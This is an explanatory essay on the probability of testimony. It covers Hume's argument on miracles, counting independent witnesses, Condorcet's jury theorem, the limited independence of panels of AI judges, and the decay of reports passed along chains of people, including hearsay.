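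Millican (2024), in *Weighing Up Hume's "Of Miracles"*, calculates how far Hume's original maxim goes wrong. In a draw with four possible outcomes, a newspaper misreports 3% of results and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong answers. A report of an outcome with a prior just under 1% is then about 49% likely to be true. Hume's comparison makes a false report of that outcome look three times as probable as it is, because it counts all the newspaper's errors when only a third of them would produce that report. In a lottery of 1,000 tickets, it would overstate the probability of a false report by a factor of 999.

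According to Earman, which urn a miracle resembles depends on the story. A report that a man walked across a lake is like the white ball case if the lake is empty whenever nobody walks on it, since making real walks rarer does not make false reports rarer. It may be closer to the lottery if the witness could instead have seen many different things, including a man held up by hidden wires.

### Motives for reporting wonders

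Price himself noticed that if we hear that number 1,500 came out first in a lottery we believe it at once, but we hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally probable. He explained that people are tempted to invent surprising stories. We scarcely believe a man who says that he passed a lottery and heard his age, the day of the month and the year drawn together, but we have no special reason to doubt him if he only tells us the numbers and we notice the coincidence ourselves.

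A motive to report a wonder raises s in the table, and a small increase can be enough to make the report doubtful. In Laplace's lottery, if one lie in 111 names 79, the report that 79 was drawn is as likely to be false as true.

Hume spends much of the second part of his essay on such motives. People enjoy surprise and wonder, and a believer may repeat a story he knows to be false for the sake of a holy cause. Earman calls these points platitudes that Hume's opponents accepted, but he uses Bayes' rule to show how much they matter. Suppose a witness never lies and would certainly report the miracle if it happened, but might be fooled by a trick or an illusion. If the miracle has a prior of 10⁻²⁰, her chance of being fooled when no miracle happens must be below about 10⁻²⁰ for her report to make the miracle more probable than not. It is hard to imagine a single witness meeting that standard.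 Earman also warns against judging a witness by the record of religious enthusiasts in general. Someone who thinks that faith should not rest on miracles and is determined to reject false ones might be fooled much less often.

Laplace applied the same reasoning to an argument he traces to Pascal. Witnesses say that God has promised an infinity of happy lives to those who obey a certain rule. However improbable this is, the expected reward seems infinite, so it seems foolish not to obey. Laplace compares these witnesses to a man who announces that the highest number in an urn has been drawn and has a strong interest in saying so. If he lies one time in ten, and half his lies name the highest of N numbers, the posterior probability of that number is less than 1/(1 + N/20). N times this probability is below 20, however large N is. A witness who promises more lives therefore can't raise the expected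 number of lives above 20, because the larger promise is proportionally less credible.

### How many witnesses would be enough

Several witnesses together might make a very improbable event credible even if one witness could not. Charles Babbage tried to calculate how many would be needed in his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*, parts of which the Victorian Web reproduces. He estimated that about 200 billion people had lived and died since the creation, and so put the odds against a resurrection at about 200 billion to one.

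In a note to the same book, Babbage raised the figure to 10¹² deaths and used the rule that, after m failures and no successes, the chance of a success next time is 1/(m+2). If each witness makes ten true statements for every false one, each report multiplies the odds of the miracle by ten. A strict reading of Hume's maxim requires the falsehood of the witnesses' joint testimony to be less probable than the miracle was beforehand. Babbage found that this takes 25 such witnesses, or 13 if they make a hundred true statements for every false one. Making the miracle merely more probable than not takes 13 and 7 witnesses respectively.

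Earman gives a more general result. If each witness would report the miracle with probability p if it happened and q if it didn't, then N matching reports multiply the odds of the miracle by (p/q)ᴺ. This factor grows without limit as N increases, provided p is greater than q. Even if the witnesses are very unreliable, and report a miracle 90% of the time when there is one and 80% when there isn't, 235 of them would overcome odds of 10¹² to 1 against it.

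Both calculations require conditional independence, which means that once you know whether the event happened, learning one witness's report doesn't change the probability of another's. Babbage assumed that the witnesses had not colluded. Ahmed (2015), in *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence that would trouble Hume. According to an explanation of his argument on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), probably no real case meets the formal requirements.

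Even slight dependence between witnesses can greatly weaken their combined testimony. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a single cause, such as a trick or a shared delusion, would make every witness report the miracle if it had not happened. Their joint testimony can then multiply the odds in favor of the miracle by at most a million, however many witnesses there are. If the odds were 10¹² to 1 against the miracle before the testimony, they would still be at least a million to one against it afterward.

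Millican adds that witnesses must be known to be independent. When followers of one religion agree on a miracle story that favours it, he thinks it will nearly always be more reasonable to suspect a shared influence than to accept the miracle. Earman insists that nothing in principle prevents people from arranging independent witnesses, but he is no more credulous in practice. He says that hundreds of millions of people reporting alien abductions would not convince him, and attributes the similarity of existing reports to the media. He also suspects that collective hysteria at faith-healing meetings leaves people no more likely to report a cure when one has happened than when none has.

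Hume allowed that testimony could establish some extraordinary events. He would accept that the whole earth was dark for eight days in January 1600 if writers in every language agreed and travellers brought home the same tradition from abroad. He would not accept that Queen Elizabeth died, reappeared a month after her burial and ruled for three more years, even if her doctors, the court and parliament all said so, because dishonesty and folly are common. The distinction is easier to defend by considering whether the reports could have a common cause, since a court might stage a death, but a single deception could not easily have reached every country.

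### Earman's charge and the replies

Earman's most serious charge is against Hume's view of induction, which, as he reads it, assigns a law of nature a probability of one after enough uniform experience. A miracle then has a prior probability of zero, which no report can raise. Scientists could not work this way. Physicists have observed vast numbers of protons without seeing one decay, but they still spend time and money looking. Hume's own example of an Indian prince who had never known a cold climate and refused to believe in frost raises the same difficulty.

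Millican replies that Hume can't have meant this, because Hume imagines testimony strong enough to form a "proof" of its own and wrote in a letter of 1761 that a weaker proof gives way to a stronger one. Earman, who knows the letter, answers that proofs that can be outweighed must have probabilities below one, in which case miracles differ only in degree from other surprising events. A Bayesian defender of Hume should probably accept that, but doing so means giving up Hume's hope of an "everlasting check" on superstition, since strong enough testimony could establish any event with a prior above zero.

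Earman's other main charge is that Hume moves between platitudes and falsehoods. All sides in the eighteenth-century debate agreed that miracles need very strong evidence, so on Earman's reading the maxim adds nothing. Millican's reading gives the maxim content, but his own lottery and horse race examples show that it is then false in general. The revised version is sound, but nobody can use it to dismiss a report without asking how such reports come about. Earman reaches much the same position when he says that doubts about religious miracles need empirical study of collective hysteria and of particular cases. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much credit Hume deserves.

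In the published version of his chapter, Millican (2025) also objects that Hume treats a miracle as an extreme case of an improbable event when he argues from all the people who have stayed dead. A Christian agrees that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, but she believes that God made an exception, and the number of ordinary deaths is little evidence about whether he would. Babbage's figure of 1/(m+2) has the same weakness, because he models resurrections as white balls that might turn up at random.

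Millican thinks the long history of miracle claims made for rival religions gives sceptics better evidence. In his judgment, none of these claims has clearly survived critical scrutiny where scrutiny was possible. In a Bayesian model, that history lowers the prior probability that supernatural agents intervene at all, and it raises the probability that people will report a miracle when none has happened.

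## Many witnesses: agreement and dependence

Suppose your neighbour tells you the library is open, and then the man across the street says the same. Like her, he walks past it on 60% of holidays and guesses on the rest, saying "open" half the time when he guesses. If the two of them looked or guessed independently, his report has the same likelihood ratio as hers, so you multiply the prior odds of 3 to 7 by four twice, which gives 48 to 7. The probability that the library is open rises to about 0.87. A third report of the same kind would raise it to about 0.96.

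This multiplication requires conditional independence, which Babbage and Earman also assumed when they counted witnesses to a miracle. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, counts reports as conditionally independent when nothing directly influences each one except the fact it concerns. Plain independence is a different condition, under which one report gives you no reason to expect the other. Two informants who separately follow the truth can't meet it. Before anyone speaks, there is a 38% chance that the man across the street will say "open". Once your neighbour has said it, the chance is 58%, because your neighbour's report makes it more likely that the library is open.

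Now suppose that the two of them always go for walks together, so that either both have looked or neither has. When neither has looked, each guesses separately. They then both say "open" with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 if the library is open, and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 if it is shut. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is 7 instead of 16, and the probability that the library is open is 0.75. Two messages from your neighbour alone would give the same probability. If the man only repeats what she told him, the ratio stays at 4 and the probability at 0.63.

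### Agreement on an unlikely answer

Agreement can be more convincing when the witnesses agree on something that was improbable beforehand. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in the *Testimony* chapter of their book.

Suppose one of n equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness has a 0.5 chance of being reliable, and otherwise picks a suspect at random. The witnesses are independent, and each names Forbes.

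| Number of suspects | Prior probability that Forbes did it | After one witness | After two witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

With more suspects, Forbes is less likely to be the culprit, but a witness who picks at random is also less likely to name him. The likelihood ratio of each report is n + 1, so it rises from 4 with three suspects to 101 with a hundred. For one witness, the higher ratio roughly offsets the lower prior, so you believe her report about as much as you trust her. With a hundred suspects, a second report naming Forbes multiplies the odds by 101 again, while the low prior enters the calculation only once.

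The effect depends on mistaken witnesses giving different answers, as in Laplace's lottery. Suppose instead that Forbes has a criminal record, and that witnesses who saw nothing name him half the time. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of only 3, and with a hundred suspects, two matching reports raise the probability that he did it to about 0.08.

### Whether agreement can create credibility

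In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis used agreeing witnesses to show how several weak reports can add up to strong evidence. He thought each report had to count for at least a little on its own. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that this wasn't necessary, because if enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth. He wanted this result to support coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another and need no foundation.

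Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, sets out the theorem that Michael Huemer used against BonJour in 1997. It shows that agreement among independent witnesses provides no support for what they say if none of them is credible individually. Each report has a likelihood ratio of one, and independent ratios multiply, so the combined ratio is also one. Olsson extended the result to listeners who may be unsure whether the witnesses are reliable or randomizing. If a single report doesn't change a listener's belief at all, he must already be certain that the witnesses are randomizing, so their agreement won't change his belief either.

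The theorem is correct, but the credibility it requires can be too small to notice. Suppose again that there are a hundred suspects, and that there is one chance in a thousand that the witnesses are all reliable; otherwise they all pick at random. The first report naming Forbes raises the probability that he did it from 0.010 to 0.011, so a listener could easily think that the report had not changed his belief. The second raises it to 0.10 and the third to 0.91.

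Poston defends BonJour with a story about his own house. One night he saw an odd shadow in his young son's room and dismissed it. The boy later said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said it too while playing with him. The children often pretended to see animals, so neither remark would have meant much alone, but together with the shadow they led Poston to search the room, where he found a snake. He argues that agreement can lead a listener to drop an assumption he had treated as certain, such as that the children were only playing. Bayes' rule can't do this, because no evidence can lower a probability of one. So Poston has the listener return to his underlying standards of evidence and adopt new starting probabilities, as you might if a coin you had assumed was fair came up heads 723 times in 1,000.

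This is a fair description of how people reason, but cases where a listener abandons an earlier certainty don't give agreement any power that the theorem rules out. Once the listener has revised his assumptions, each report has some credibility. A listener who had allowed a small chance of a real snake from the start could have reached the same conclusion by Bayes' rule. Poston replies that rationality doesn't require the listener to have allowed for that chance.

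Huemer later gave up his objection. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article of the same name, he says that coherentists needn't assume conditional independence, only that once one witness has asserted a claim, the other is more likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false. Suppose two witnesses each say "yes" half the time whatever the truth, but give the same answer 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. One "yes" is no evidence either way, but two have a likelihood ratio of four in favor of the claim. But two answers of "no" have the same ratio, so the witnesses' joint denial would also be evidence for the claim.

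To avoid this, Huemer reinterprets a witness's having no credibility alone to mean that her assertion has no effect when the other witness doesn't make the same assertion. That removes the problem, but your neighbour and the man across the street already meet this condition, since "open" from one and "shut" from the other cancel out. Under this condition, an assertion also raises the probability of the claim if you hear it before you know what the other witness will say. A coherentist who accepts this revision therefore nearly agrees with Lewis. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, though he no longer thinks that probability theory refutes it.

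Witnesses can also support one another without saying the same thing. In *Coherence and Reliability in Judicial Reasoning*, Schubert and Olsson (2013) imagine three witnesses: one testifies that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he owns the right type of gun, and the third that he deposited a large sum soon afterwards. Philosophers have tried to measure how well such claims fit together. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Another measure, which Olsson and David Glass proposed independently, divides the same probability by the probability that at least one claim is true. When two witnesses name the same one of n suspects, Shogenji's measure is n, because it captures how striking the agreement is, while the other is 1, because it captures how complete the agreement is.

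Bovens and Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are equally reliable. In the table of suspects, for example, going from two suspects to three raises Shogenji's measure from 2 to 3 and leaves the other measure at 1, but the probability that Forbes did it, after two witnesses, falls from 0.90 to 0.89. Huemer objects that a fair comparison would also give each individual claim the same prior in both sets, and that the proof fails once this condition is added.

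Schubert and Olsson argue that coherence is a better guide to whether the witnesses are reliable. They prove that if the witnesses are either all reliable or all unreliable, a higher value of Shogenji's measure always makes reliability more probable. Suppose the two who named Forbes are either both reliable or both unreliable. Going from two suspects to three then raises the probability that they are reliable from 0.67 to 0.75, although the probability that Forbes did it stays at 0.83. With only one witness, the probability that she is reliable would stay at 0.5, because reliable and randomizing witnesses name Forbes equally often.

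### Condorcet's jury theorem

Witnesses who disagree raise a different problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet studied in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his jury theorem for jurors who choose between two answers, are each right with the same probability p, and vote independently. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with jury size (counting only odd sizes) and approaches one.

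If each juror is right with probability 0.6, all three jurors on a panel are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 11 jurors the figure is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98. If jurors are right only 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 of them to reach 0.98. When jurors are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

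These figures describe a jury before it votes. Once you have seen the votes, you can do better. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, shows that, for a given p and prior, your confidence should depend only on the margin m, the number of votes for the winning answer minus the number against it. If that answer had prior probability h, then:

P(majority is right given the votes) = hpᵐ / (hpᵐ + (1−h)(1−p)ᵐ)

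Each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by p/(1−p), and each vote against it divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, leaving only the margin. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is more likely to be right, because its margin is 14 instead of 12. With p = 0.6 and a prior of one half, its probability of being right is 0.997, compared with 0.992 for the first.

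Few people would believe that only the margin of votes matters in a real jury, with good reason. If 1,000 jurors are each right 60% of the time, about 600 should vote for the correct answer, so a vote of 507 to 493 is strong evidence that they are right less often than that. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, show that the size of the jury matters again when the listener has to learn p, the probability that each juror is right, from the votes. If the listener starts by treating every value of p from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely, a 12 to 0 verdict is right with probability 0.9999 and a 507 to 493 verdict with probability 0.67.

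List notes another exception, which arises when jurors are better at recognizing one answer than the other. Suppose that 60% vote "guilty" when the defendant is guilty and 20% do when he is innocent. A "guilty" vote triples the odds of guilt, but an "innocent" vote only halves them. Each pair of opposing votes therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a large jury that convicts by one vote provides stronger evidence of guilt than a small jury that does the same.

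### Evidence that all the jurors share

Jurors' votes aren't independent even when a secret ballot stops them from copying one another, because they have heard the same witnesses. If one of those witnesses lied convincingly, many jurors will make the same mistake. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, assume that the truth affects the votes only through the shared evidence. The votes are then independent once the evidence is fixed, but not when only the truth is fixed. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

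For example, suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90% of cases and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single juror is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, where the second term is the probability that the evidence is misleading and the juror misreads it. The table compares such jurors with independent ones who are equally accurate.

| Jurors | Majority right, independent votes | Majority right, shared evidence |
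|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 101 | over 0.9999 | 0.90 |

In a small jury the difference hardly matters, because most errors come from individual jurors misreading the evidence. A large jury removes those errors but not errors in the evidence itself. Dietrich and List point out that some standards of proof may then be impossible to meet. If the prior probability of guilt is one half and a court requires 0.95 to convict, even a unanimous jury of a million can't meet that standard in this example, because its verdict shows only whether the evidence favors guilt or innocence.

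Holding fixed everything the jurors have in common, including the heat of the courtroom, can make their remaining errors independent. But the original theorem would then require jurors to be right more often than wrong under every set of circumstances, even when a convincing liar testifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a tension between independence and competence, and suggests assuming only that favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally unfavourable ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) summarize the resulting kind of theorem as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". For example, if people are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches 80% as the crowd grows.

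Other models represent dependence as correlation between votes, without modelling its source. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews this work. In 1992 Krishna Ladha gave conditions on the voters' average accuracy and correlation under which the majority still does better than the average voter. The following year he modelled votes that depend on a shared random component, and found that the majority's advantage shrinks as the correlation rises. Negative correlation can help, because when people make different mistakes, those mistakes tend to cancel out. In Braha and de Aguiar's own simulations of people who influence one another before voting, networks with a few highly connected members produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities.

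A simple way to express the loss is to ask how many independent votes would vary as much, on average, as the correlated ones. For n votes with an average correlation of ρ, this effective number is:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.25, ten votes count as about three independent votes, and no number of votes counts as more than four, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ.

The effective number does not determine how accurate the majority will be. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, studies voters who each copy an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader is as accurate as they are, the correlation between their votes is π². Suppose everyone is right 60% of the time and π is 0.2, giving a correlation of only 0.04. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority of a large crowd is almost certainly wrong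 too. As the crowd grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 60%, the same as one voter's. If π is 0.1, each voter is right with probability 0.54 even when the leader is wrong, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100%.

Voters with no leader might instead be right about 70% of the time on half of all questions and just over 50% on the other half. Their average accuracy is again 60% and their correlation 0.04, but a large enough crowd of them will almost always be right. Braha and de Aguiar credit Serguei Kaniovski with the general point that accuracy and correlation together do not determine how well a majority performs.

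### How many votes an AI panel is worth

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another, and many pool the verdicts of several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

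The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, so the odds that their answer was right were about ten to one. With independent errors, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time, which gives odds of about 5,000 to one.

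People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers, but that doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes. On a separate test that involved choosing the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found the same problem among stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91–93% of one set of response pairs correctly, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated the value of using a panel of 21 judges, made by combining models with different prompts, to check labels for online shopping data.

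| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges built from five small open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Choosing models from different companies makes their answers less independent than one might expect. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, but Kohli found a much smaller gap, and each of his three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. Accuracy may matter more than family, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five small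 models to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8.

More independent votes did not always make the majority more accurate. That mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Hossain and colleagues therefore warn against using the effective number to predict a majority's accuracy. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximate formula for making this prediction, which treats the panel as n_eff independent voters. The formula gives about 71% for Kohli's panel, close to the actual 72%, even though it assumes two possible answers and his task had three. For GPT, Claude and Grok it gives about 97%, higher than the actual 93.3%.

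Panels also differ in whether they beat their best member. The *SynthAVE* panel did better than any single judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Most of the errors fell on one tempting wrong answer, as with the witnesses who all named Forbes because of his record.

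At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would have had to know which one to believe. Kohli tried giving more weight to better judges, and the most stable methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to dependence. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, proves a jury theorem for agents that learn how reliable they are and abstain when they lack confidence. Abstention should remove weak voters, but the proof assumes that the agents' private judgments are independent, so the theorem does not cover mistakes they share.

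People who consult several AI advisers also have to interpret disagreement. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers should split, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the advisers will split this way on about 61% of questions. A close vote should still lower confidence. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes. After an 8 to 6 split, List's formula for a margin of two gives a probability of only 0.845.

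If a panel of advisers disagrees less often than independent advisers would, and easy questions or differences in accuracy don't explain it, the advisers probably share some errors. We can't tell from the votes alone whether a particular unanimous answer is one of those errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the panel on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to find out which members get the same examples wrong before relying on their agreement.

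## Reports passed from person to person

News often reaches you through a chain of people. Your neighbour looks at the library and tells her brother, he tells a colleague, and eventually someone tells you. Only the neighbour saw the library, and anyone in the chain can get the message wrong.

In the simplest model, the message is either "open" or "shut". Each person, starting with the neighbour, passes on what she saw or heard with probability q and otherwise says the opposite. Let sₙ be the probability that the nth person's message is true. This happens if the previous message was true and she repeats it, or if it was false and she reverses it:

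sₙ = q·sₙ₋₁ + (1−q)(1−sₙ₋₁)

Subtracting one half from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance from one half by 2q−1. The chain starts from the truth itself, so s₀ = 1 and:

sₙ = (1 + (2q−1)ⁿ) / 2

If q is 0.9, the neighbour's own report has a likelihood ratio of 9. By the fifth person, the message is true with probability 0.66, and the likelihood ratio has fallen to about 2.

People rarely reverse a message on purpose, but the formula also applies when they forget it and guess. Suppose each person repeats the message with probability 0.8 and otherwise guesses, saying "open" half the time. Half the guesses match the forgotten message, so q is again 0.9, and the probability that nobody in a chain of n people guesses is 0.8ⁿ. A chain of five therefore works like a single source in Bovens and Hartmann's model with r = 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

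Mistakes may also all be in the same direction. For example, anyone who forgets might say "open" because an open library makes a better story. The table gives the likelihood ratio of "open" in each kind of chain, then the probability that the library is open, given a prior of 0.3.

| People in the chain | Those who forget guess | Those who forget say "open" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 (0.79) | 5.0 (0.68) |
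| 5 | 2.0 (0.46) | 1.5 (0.39) |
| 10 | 1.24 (0.35) | 1.12 (0.32) |
| 20 | 1.02 (0.30) | 1.01 (0.30) |

The two chains differ more when the message is "shut". If people guess, a longer chain weakens "shut" as much as it weakens "open". If they only ever invent "open", "shut" is conclusive however long the chain is, as it was when the neighbour with the overdue book said it.

### Why retelling adds no information

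Suppose the message that reaches you depends on the library only through what your neighbour said. Its likelihood ratio is then a weighted average of the ratios of the things she might have said, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. If her "open" has the largest ratio, 9, no retold version can have a higher one.

In general, processing a message can't increase the information it carries, on average, about the event behind it. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. The neighbour's report carries 0.53 bits and the fifth person's carries 0.08, where one bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

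Someone in the middle of the chain can add information by walking past the library herself, but she is then a second witness. A patient may also learn more from a doctor's explanation of a test result than from the printout, because the doctor knows what such results mean and the patient does not. But the inequality compares the value of the two messages to a listener who can interpret both.

### Two calculations from 1699

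George Hooper, later Bishop of Bath and Wells, anonymously published a paper on this problem, *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, in the Royal Society's journal. He measured trust in money. If someone you trust at five-sixths tells you that £1,200 is coming to you, the news is worth £1,000. If you hear it instead from an equally trusted second person, who heard it from the first, it is worth five-sixths of that, or about £833. Certainty shrinks with each retelling, just as the present value of a debt shrinks the later it is due. If each person passes on 100/106 of the certainty, which corresponds to 6% interest, half is gone after 12 people.

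For witnesses who agree, Hooper multiplied the doubts instead. If two witnesses are each five-sixths reliable, their doubts multiply to 1/36, so he put the certainty at 35/36. That is the probability that at least one of them is right, which includes cases where they contradict each other. Their agreement rules out those cases, and for a yes-or-no question with even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives 25/26.

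The mathematician John Craig published a more ambitious calculation in the same year, in a Latin book whose French title is *Principes mathématiques de théologie chrétienne*. He counted probability in units with no upper limit. Each first-hand witness contributed one unit by speaking or ten by writing. Craig then subtracted units for "suspicion", taking off a tenth of a unit for every reteller and a hundredth for every copyist. He also subtracted a hundredth after 50 years, and this deduction grew with the square of the time because he pictured doubt as a steady force that speeds up the mind as gravity speeds up a falling stone.

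Craig calculated that, with four Gospel writers, the probability of the story of Christ would have run out by about 800 if it had been passed on only by word of mouth. The written story still had about 28 units of probability in 1696, as much as if 28 disciples had told it to you in person, and would run out in 3150. He thought that Christ had to return before then, and that people who expected him soon were mistaken. MacTutor's *John Craig* gives the year as 3144, but Craig's own text has 3150.

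Craig chose all these rates himself, and his formula turns negative after 3150, which makes no sense for a measure of support. He did say that the probability would never vanish, only become too small to notice. The formula also handles separate lines of copies badly, because it multiplies the total by the number of lines, so the support from a thousand lines would reach zero in the same year as the support from one.

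### What Laplace corrected

In *On the Probability of Testimonies*, Laplace calculated the probability that a report passed along a chain of people is true. The report is of a number drawn from an urn, and anyone who misreports it picks one of the other numbers at random. With two numbers in the urn, his result is the decay formula above, except that each person may have a different accuracy. With N numbers, the probability falls towards the prior, 1/N, as the chain gets longer, whereas Hooper's certainty falls to zero.

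In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace imagined a report of an incident passing through a chain of 20 people, and gave each person's testimony a probability of 9/10. He calculated that the probability of the incident would then be less than 1/8. He complained that historians paid too little attention to this decline, which he compared to looking at an object through many panes of glass.

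The meaning of his figure of 1/8 depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If the message is one of 1,000 lottery numbers, the 20th person's report raises its probability from 0.001 to about 0.12, a likelihood ratio of roughly 139. On a yes-or-no question, the ratio after the same 20 people is 1.02. The ratio is higher for the lottery because, as with his single witness, false reports are spread over many wrong numbers.

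The most serious weakness in Craig's dates and Laplace's panes of glass is that they describe a single chain of reports, whereas people can compare written copies and check one chain against another. Hooper saw this, and supposed that a written copy might last 100 or 200 years and lose only one part in 101 of its certainty. A single line of copies would then keep half its certainty for 7,000 to 14,000 years. Several lines that agreed could make the story more credible at the end than one copy had made it at the start.

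Comparing copies can even stop the decay. Suppose that every generation has many copies of a yes-or-no record, and that each new scribe compares three at random and copies the majority answer, but writes the opposite one time in ten. The share of correct copies settles at about 85% and stays there as long as the pool remains large. In a single line of copies with the same error rate, the chance that a copy is correct falls towards 50%. Laplace thought that printing could slow the loss but never stop it, and he was right in the sense that fires and wars can destroy the whole pool.

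Agreement between chains is also stronger evidence when the chains begin with different witnesses. If four separate chains of five people each report "open", their combined likelihood ratio is about 15, compared with 9 for a single eyewitness. If all four chains start with your neighbour and branch out from her, the ratio is about 7, and adding more branches can't raise it above the 9 you would get from hearing her directly.

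### Hearsay

Courts face the same problem when a witness testifies to what somebody else said. Under the United States Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as evidence that its content is true. Your neighbour's remark about the library isn't hearsay if a party offers it only to explain why you walked there, because the court then needs to know only that she made it.

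The Federal Rules exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. Exceptions cover statements made in circumstances that seem to favour accuracy, such as routine business records and remarks against the speaker's interest. When one person reports what a second said about a third, each layer needs its own exception. The usual justification is that the absent speaker took no oath and nobody can cross-examine her. In the model's terms, the jury has no good way to estimate her q.

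Under England's Civil Evidence Act 1995, hearsay is instead admissible in civil cases, and the court considers how much weight it deserves, taking into account whether it has passed through several people. This is closer to what a Bayesian would do, since evidence with a likelihood ratio near one does no harm to someone who gives it correspondingly little weight. The best arguments for excluding hearsay are that jurors may give it more weight than it deserves, and that exclusion pushes parties to produce the original witness.

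Schum's analysis of chained evidence shows how much evidential value a second-hand report can lose. His three attributes of a witness apply to everyone in the chain, so a report that passes through two people can go wrong at six points. If each step is right 90% of the time, the decay formula gives a 0.63 probability that the final report is correct, and a likelihood ratio of 1.7.

The loss also depends on how common the original statement is. Let E be the event that a bystander named the defendant, and suppose that a second person testifies to E with probability h if it happened and f if it didn't. The likelihood ratio of this testimony is:

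(P(E given guilt) + d) / (P(E given innocence) + d), where d = f/(h−f)

Suppose the person retelling the bystander's statement reports it with probability h = 0.9 if she made it and f = 0.1 if she did not. If she would name the defendant with probability 0.9 when he is guilty and 0.1 when he is innocent, her statement has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the retold version has 4.6. If those probabilities are 0.009 and 0.001, her statement still has a ratio of 9, but the retold version has only 1.06, because a false report of such a rare statement is more probable than a true one, as with Laplace's one white ball.

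### Retellers with opinions

The models so far assume that people in the chain make mistakes at random, but real people interpret what they hear in light of what they already believe. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied how languages change when each learner learns from the one before, but their mathematics also applies to other messages. Each learner applies Bayes' rule to the evidence she receives, picks a hypothesis at random with probabilities equal to her posterior, and then produces evidence for the next learner. As the chain grows longer, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability that the learners all give it, whatever the first learner saw.

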